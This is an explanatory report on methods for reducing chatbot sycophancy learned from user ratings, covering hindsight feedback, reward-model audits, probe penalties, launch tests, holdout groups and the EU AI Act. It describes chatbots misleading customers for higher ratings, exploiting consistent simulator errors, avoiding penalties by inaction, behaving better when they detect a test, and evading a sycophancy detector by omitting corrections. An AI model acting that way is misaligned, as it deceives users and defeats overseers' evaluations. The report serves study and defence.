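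This works only if the raters are accurate. If they prefer flattery in most of the 30 pairs where the user is wrong, counting those pairs more heavily makes the problem worse. A company has to check how raters judge each type of claim before it changes any weights, and it can't copy the weights from another dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 percentage points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

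Random invitations to rate address a different problem: users choose when to press a button. In the self-selection example, the few voluntary ratings left true satisfaction almost unknown. Suppose the company instead asks users to rate 200 randomly chosen flattering answers, and 120 reply, 84 of them satisfied. Satisfaction in the sample must then lie between 42% and 82%, whatever the other 80 think. That range is still wide, but a higher response rate would narrow it.

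Companies can also use the invitations to correct the ordinary ratings. The standard method weights each rating by one divided by the probability that such a user would leave it. If 700 of every 1,000 users were satisfied with each kind of answer, the weights in the self-selection example would be:

| Rating | Number | Weight | Users represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up for flattery | 20 | 35 | 700 |
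| Thumbs-down for flattery | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| Thumbs-up for correction | 5 | 140 | 700 |
| Thumbs-down for correction | 10 | 30 | 300 |

The weights remove the apparent preference for flattery. But the company can't calculate them from its logs alone, because they depend on how satisfied the users who gave no rating were. It needs the invitations or other outside information to estimate them. The weighting is also unreliable when ratings are rare, since one accidental thumbs-up for a correction would count as 140 satisfied users.

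None of these methods help if users are sincerely satisfied with bad advice. In that case, the company needs to ask for feedback at a different time or ask different people.

### Ratings given with hindsight

A delayed rating lets people judge advice after they have seen its results. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a faster version, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

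In the main setting, an online shop, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought a product that lacked a required feature got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 got 0.8.

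Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest one claims that a television has 8K, and the customer buys it, 90% confident that the claim is true. A television with 8K has a utility of 1 and one without it has a utility of −1, so before delivery the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and would rate the dishonest chatbot higher. The actual utility is −1, so collecting the rating after the customer has seen the television would favour the honest chatbot.

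The simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues use a separate language model to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can't improve that prediction by making a product sound better. They argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the predictions contain mistakes. This is true if the mistakes are random and there aren't too many. If the simulator is wrong about the television 20% of the time, the lie still has an expected utility of −0.6. But a chatbot could learn to exploit a consistent mistake. If the simulator always overrated one brand, training would favour recommending it.

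The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger Llama model as both the rater and the simulator. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight feedback, but true utility fell with immediate feedback and rose with hindsight feedback.

Two hundred people recruited online then tested two of the trained models, 100 for each model. Each participant had a shopping requirement, chose what to ask, and read answers that the model had generated in advance. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

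| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two models received almost identical immediate ratings, so an A/B test based on those ratings would have shown no advantage for the second model. For the first model, the ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers actually did.

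This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can matter, but shopping is a favourable case because the outcome arrives within minutes and has a clear right answer. Liang and colleagues also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so a chatbot could avoid bad hindsight ratings by talking everyone out of buying, much as Cursor's Composer avoided penalties by not editing. The positive average utility shows that this didn't happen here, but a company would need to watch for it.

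Training with hindsight reduced sycophancy only slightly. On one general sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667. Hallucination scores improved more.

Real delayed ratings have other problems. People who had a bad experience may have left by then, and many things besides the chatbot affect how a relationship or a job turns out. Delayed ratings also don't help if the user never discovers the mistake, as with most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs. Those users might still have been pleased if asked again a month later.

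### Auditing the reward model

Before training a chatbot on a reward model, a company can check whether the reward model favours answers that agree with the user. In the audit by Shapira and colleagues, differences in style between answers may have affected the scores. An audit can avoid this problem by using the same two answers and changing only the user's opinion.

For example, one answer might state that muscle and fat are different tissues and can't turn into each other, and the other that unused muscle gradually becomes fat. The reward model scores both, first for a user who holds the true belief and then for one who holds the false belief. These scores are invented:

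| User's belief | True answer | False answer | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| False | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The audit compares the two gaps in the last column, which would be equal if the user's opinion had no effect on the reward model's scores. Their average, 0.65, is the reward for truth. The user's opinion moves the gap 0.85 above or below that average, and this shift is the reward for agreement. Here the reward for agreement is larger than the reward for truth, so the false answer scores higher when the user believes it.

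An audit that tested only false beliefs couldn't separate these two parts. It would show a gap of 0.2 in favour of the false answer, but a reward model that was bad at recognising the truth could produce the same gap.

Average gaps can still mislead under strong optimisation, so the company should also draw many answers and check which ones score highest. It has to repeat the audit whenever it retrains the reward model. The test questions must cover the subjects that users ask about, because a reward model that passes an audit on anatomy and geography may still misjudge a user's business plan.

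### Penalising agreement

If the audit finds a problem, the company can subtract a penalty from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues proposed, but it needs a way to detect agreement. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an early detector built inside the reward model.

Their detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on answers labelled sycophantic or not, then changed the reward to

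new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

To choose λ, they generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much the two scores varied. They wanted the original reward to count for more than the penalty, so they set λ to make the penalty typically vary 75% as much as the reward.

In the main test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the comments more positive. Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the comment with the highest reward from N candidates, with N up to 32. As N increased, the selected comments depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward model, but less with the penalty.

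This shows that a reward model can contain enough information to correct its own bias. But the test covered only one kind of sycophancy and used best-of-N sampling instead of training. *From Constitutions to Control* later tested a similar penalty in training. The measure also misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, so a model that praised every poem equally would appear unsycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be unreliable on new kinds of data. They also note that the method requires access to the reward model, which matters less to a company that trains its own.

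Another approach is to split the reward into two scores. One learns to predict agreement with the user, and the other learns to predict the rest of what raters like without being correlated with the first. The company then trains the chatbot only on the second score. But users are often right, so agreement is correlated with accuracy, and removing everything that goes with agreement also removes some of the reward for accuracy. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

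### Setting a minimum for helpfulness

Companies usually combine rewards as a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. The Meta AI assistant's unnecessary goodbyes show how this can go wrong. Han and colleagues used a different set of prompts for each reward, so the replies scored for predicted hearts were not also scored for helpfulness. The helpfulness reward could discourage the goodbyes only indirectly, through what the model learned from other prompts.

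Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. Suppose a user says hello and the model considers three replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goodbye | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A plain greeting | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| A warm greeting | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The goodbye has the highest sum. If a reply must score at least 1.3 for helpfulness before hearts count, the warm greeting wins.

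Han and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it has weaknesses. The helpfulness model may score agreement highly, in which case flattering answers will pass. Training will also push the agent towards replies that earn the most hearts while only just passing, so a low threshold gives little protection. The rule also has to apply to every reply. If only the average has to stay above the threshold, good answers to most users can offset harmful answers to a few, which is the pattern Williams and colleagues saw when 2% of users were gameable.

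A minimum might also have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because adding new rewards to a weighted sum dilutes the existing ones but doesn't lower a fixed minimum.

### Tests before release

A launch test for sycophancy needs claims that deserve agreement as well as claims that don't. Otherwise, a model that disagrees with every claim gets a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader covers both cases. They also released SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree. The messages cover five kinds of content, from facts to the user's own work, and use seven tactics, such as flattery, hostility and claims of authority.

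SycoDrift labels its claims as invalid, contested, or one of two kinds of unverifiable, with no category for true claims. A company that used it alone could learn how often its model gives in, but not how often it wrongly corrects someone. The tactics also overlap. Two automated judges both found the intended tactic in 75.7% of a sample of messages but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. SycoDrift is therefore better for comparing models overall than for identifying which tactic works on them.

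General tests missed the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, so a company should also test on conversations like those it trained on. It can take real prompts, add a note or earlier messages suggesting that the user is vulnerable, and compare the model's answers with and without the addition. This is much more sensitive than reading conversations at random. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the model gives half of them harmful answers, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about ten such answers. In 500 matched pairs, about 250 of the answers to the prompts with the addition would be harmful, and few of the others would be.

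OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult conversations with earlier models, including a set for users under 18 that covers emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of that set. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that flatters users but not testers would pass even a written test that separated warranted from unwarranted agreement well. Realistic prompts taken from ordinary use should be harder to recognise as tests, which is another reason to prefer them.

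### Frozen baselines and holdout groups

A/B tests against the previous version can miss slow drift. For example, positive sentiment among Meta's AI characters rose 15 points, an average of roughly one percentage point per update. A company would need about 39,000 independent responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 175 from each to detect the full 15-point change by comparing the newest version with the first.

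Tracking sycophancy over time requires a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with a dated version from 15 August. In the GPT-6 Astra card, by contrast, the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. OpenAI also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its tests and graders change. Using later versions of older models is reasonable for showing that a new model improves on what users have now, but outsiders can't compare scores across cards to see whether sycophancy has gradually increased over two years.

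A fixed baseline may be a poor one. Comparing later models only with GG, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, would have set a low standard. Some tests should instead compare a model's answers with a judgement of what they should have been.

A company can use a long-running holdout group to look for harms that take months to appear. It randomly assigns some users to a model trained without user signals and keeps them on it while everyone else gets the usual updates. It then compares the two groups on regret, dependence and whether people were still glad they had taken the advice, as well as on retention. Apart from the user signals, the two models should be as similar as possible, so the company has to pay for an extra training run at every major update.

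Comparing users with such a group could reveal quite rare harms. If training on user signals raised the rate of heightened emotional attachment by half, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.225%, a test with about 52,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would need only a tiny fraction of them for this test.

Holdouts have practical and ethical limits. People who leave the service are hard to follow, and those who stay may be the most attached to it. The company shouldn't withhold urgent safety fixes from either group, and it needs a rule for stopping the test if one group is clearly worse off. It must also avoid using user signals to choose which holdout models to launch, because releasing only the ones users like best would again select for user approval.

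### Who can stop a release

Tests are useful only if a bad result can change the launch decision. Before April 2025, OpenAI used some of its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even if it could detect them only through proxy measurements or testers' impressions.

Testers can be wrong, and some dislike any change in tone. A company could ask them to record specific objections and examples before they see the A/B results, then have someone outside the product team decide. That would make it harder to dismiss a serious doubt as a matter of taste when engagement figures are good. It would also let the company check later whose warnings had been right.

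The GPT-6 Astra card describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely. These tests show that a company can make the use of a model conditional on its behaviour. They are mainly a response to the dangers of a powerful agent with strong hacking skills, however, so they don't show that a flattering personality would now block a release.

### What recent launch tests report

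Published results suggest that sycophancy has fallen since GPT-4o, though companies measure it in different ways. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version (lower is better). Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that the prevalence of sycophancy in the main model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

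The second result shows a better use of an A/B test than counting thumbs-ups, because it measures how the model behaved with real users instead of how much they liked it. But the live figures were preliminary. Many users also found GPT-5 cold, and a lower sycophancy score doesn't show whether the model lost only unwarranted praise or some warmth too.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring only sycophancy would have missed this trade-off. Anthropic also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

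In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5 that cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The GPT-6 Astra card covers mental health, hallucination and deception, but its safety, health and alignment sections have no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may measure it under another name or leave the results out. Either way, outsiders can less easily check whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to make sycophancy tests part of the launch process.

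### Overcorrection and gamed detectors

The audit example shows how easily a remedy can overshoot. The reward model there gave a bonus of 0.85 for agreement, so the company might subtract 0.85 from every agreeing answer. The true answer would then win by 0.65 whatever the user believed. Suppose the starting model confirms true beliefs 90% of the time and agrees with false ones 30% of the time, and that 900 of every 1,000 beliefs users express are true. At β = 1, training would have these effects:

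| Mistakes per 1,000 beliefs | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false belief | 34 | 18 |
| Disputes a true belief | 22 | 49 |
| Total | 56 | 68 |

The penalty nearly halves sycophancy but increases the total number of mistakes, because it also leads the agent to dispute some true beliefs, which are much more common than false ones. It might still be worthwhile if agreeing with a false belief does more harm than disputing a true one, as it would when someone is planning to stop taking a medicine, but probably not for trivia. Penalising agreement only when the belief is false avoids the problem, but then the company needs a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false.

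Training a model not to flatter may also make it colder. A detector trained on flattering examples may react to warmth itself, so the model learns to drop sympathy along with false praise. Testers should therefore judge tone and accuracy separately, since a model can be kind when correcting someone and harsh to someone who is right.

Models can also learn to evade the detector. In the muscle example, suppose a detector catches 90% of the agreeing answers but misses those that agree by leaving out the correction, which make up 3% of all answers. A heavy penalty eliminates the answers it catches, but at β = 5, training raises the share it misses to about 25%. The detector would then flag almost no answers as sycophantic, although a quarter of them would still mislead the user.

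The company can catch this by using a second detector, or preferably a group of human judges, only for testing. If the model's scores improve steadily on the training detector but not on the separate test, the model is probably exploiting the training detector. But two detectors based on similar language models may miss the same things, such as the subtle steering that got past Williams and colleagues' filters.

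### Reasons to keep user signals

A company that stopped using user feedback because of these problems would lose a good way of finding mistakes. Judging by the BlenderBot 3 data, a reviewer who reads answers with a thumbs-down will find about three times as many bad ones as a reviewer who reads unrated answers. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users also know what they were trying to do. An expert may not realise that a correct recipe was useless because the user had no oven, but the user's complaint reveals this. Paid annotators have preferences of their own, so replacing users with annotators would exchange one bias for another. Users also noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 model update within days, after the company's formal tests had missed it.

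Feedback is probably safest when companies use it to choose which conversations to examine and let someone other than the user decide what the model should have said. A thumbs-down can send an answer to a reviewer, who checks whether the user was right. If so, the company can train on a better answer or add the case to its tests. OpenAI does something similar for hallucination, since the GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of performance in cases that users flagged. Because users don't report mistakes they haven't noticed, companies should also review a random sample of unrated conversations.

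Training directly on user approval is easier to defend when the user can judge the result. It is largely up to users whether a joke was funny or a summary was too long, but not whether their symptoms need a doctor. A company could give ratings more weight in the first kind of conversation and little or none in the second, though it would need to sort conversations accurately and check whether training the model to win praise in one kind affects its answers in the other.

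### The EU's rule on feedback loops

European law already addresses part of the problem. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

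High-risk systems include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and access to education, along with safety components of certain products. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because many people use it or ask it for personal advice. The duty would therefore be more likely to cover a recruitment assistant that learns from employers' choices than ChatGPT or Meta AI in ordinary use.

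The wording also leaves room for argument about whether it covers the ways chatbots learn. It fits a popularity loop well, because the system's earlier outputs shape its later training data. It is less clear whether the wording covers sycophancy, since the bias may come from users' ratings instead. A company that trains a new version separately and then releases it could also argue that the released system never continued to learn, even if the cycle takes only a few hours.

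The Act originally set the duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
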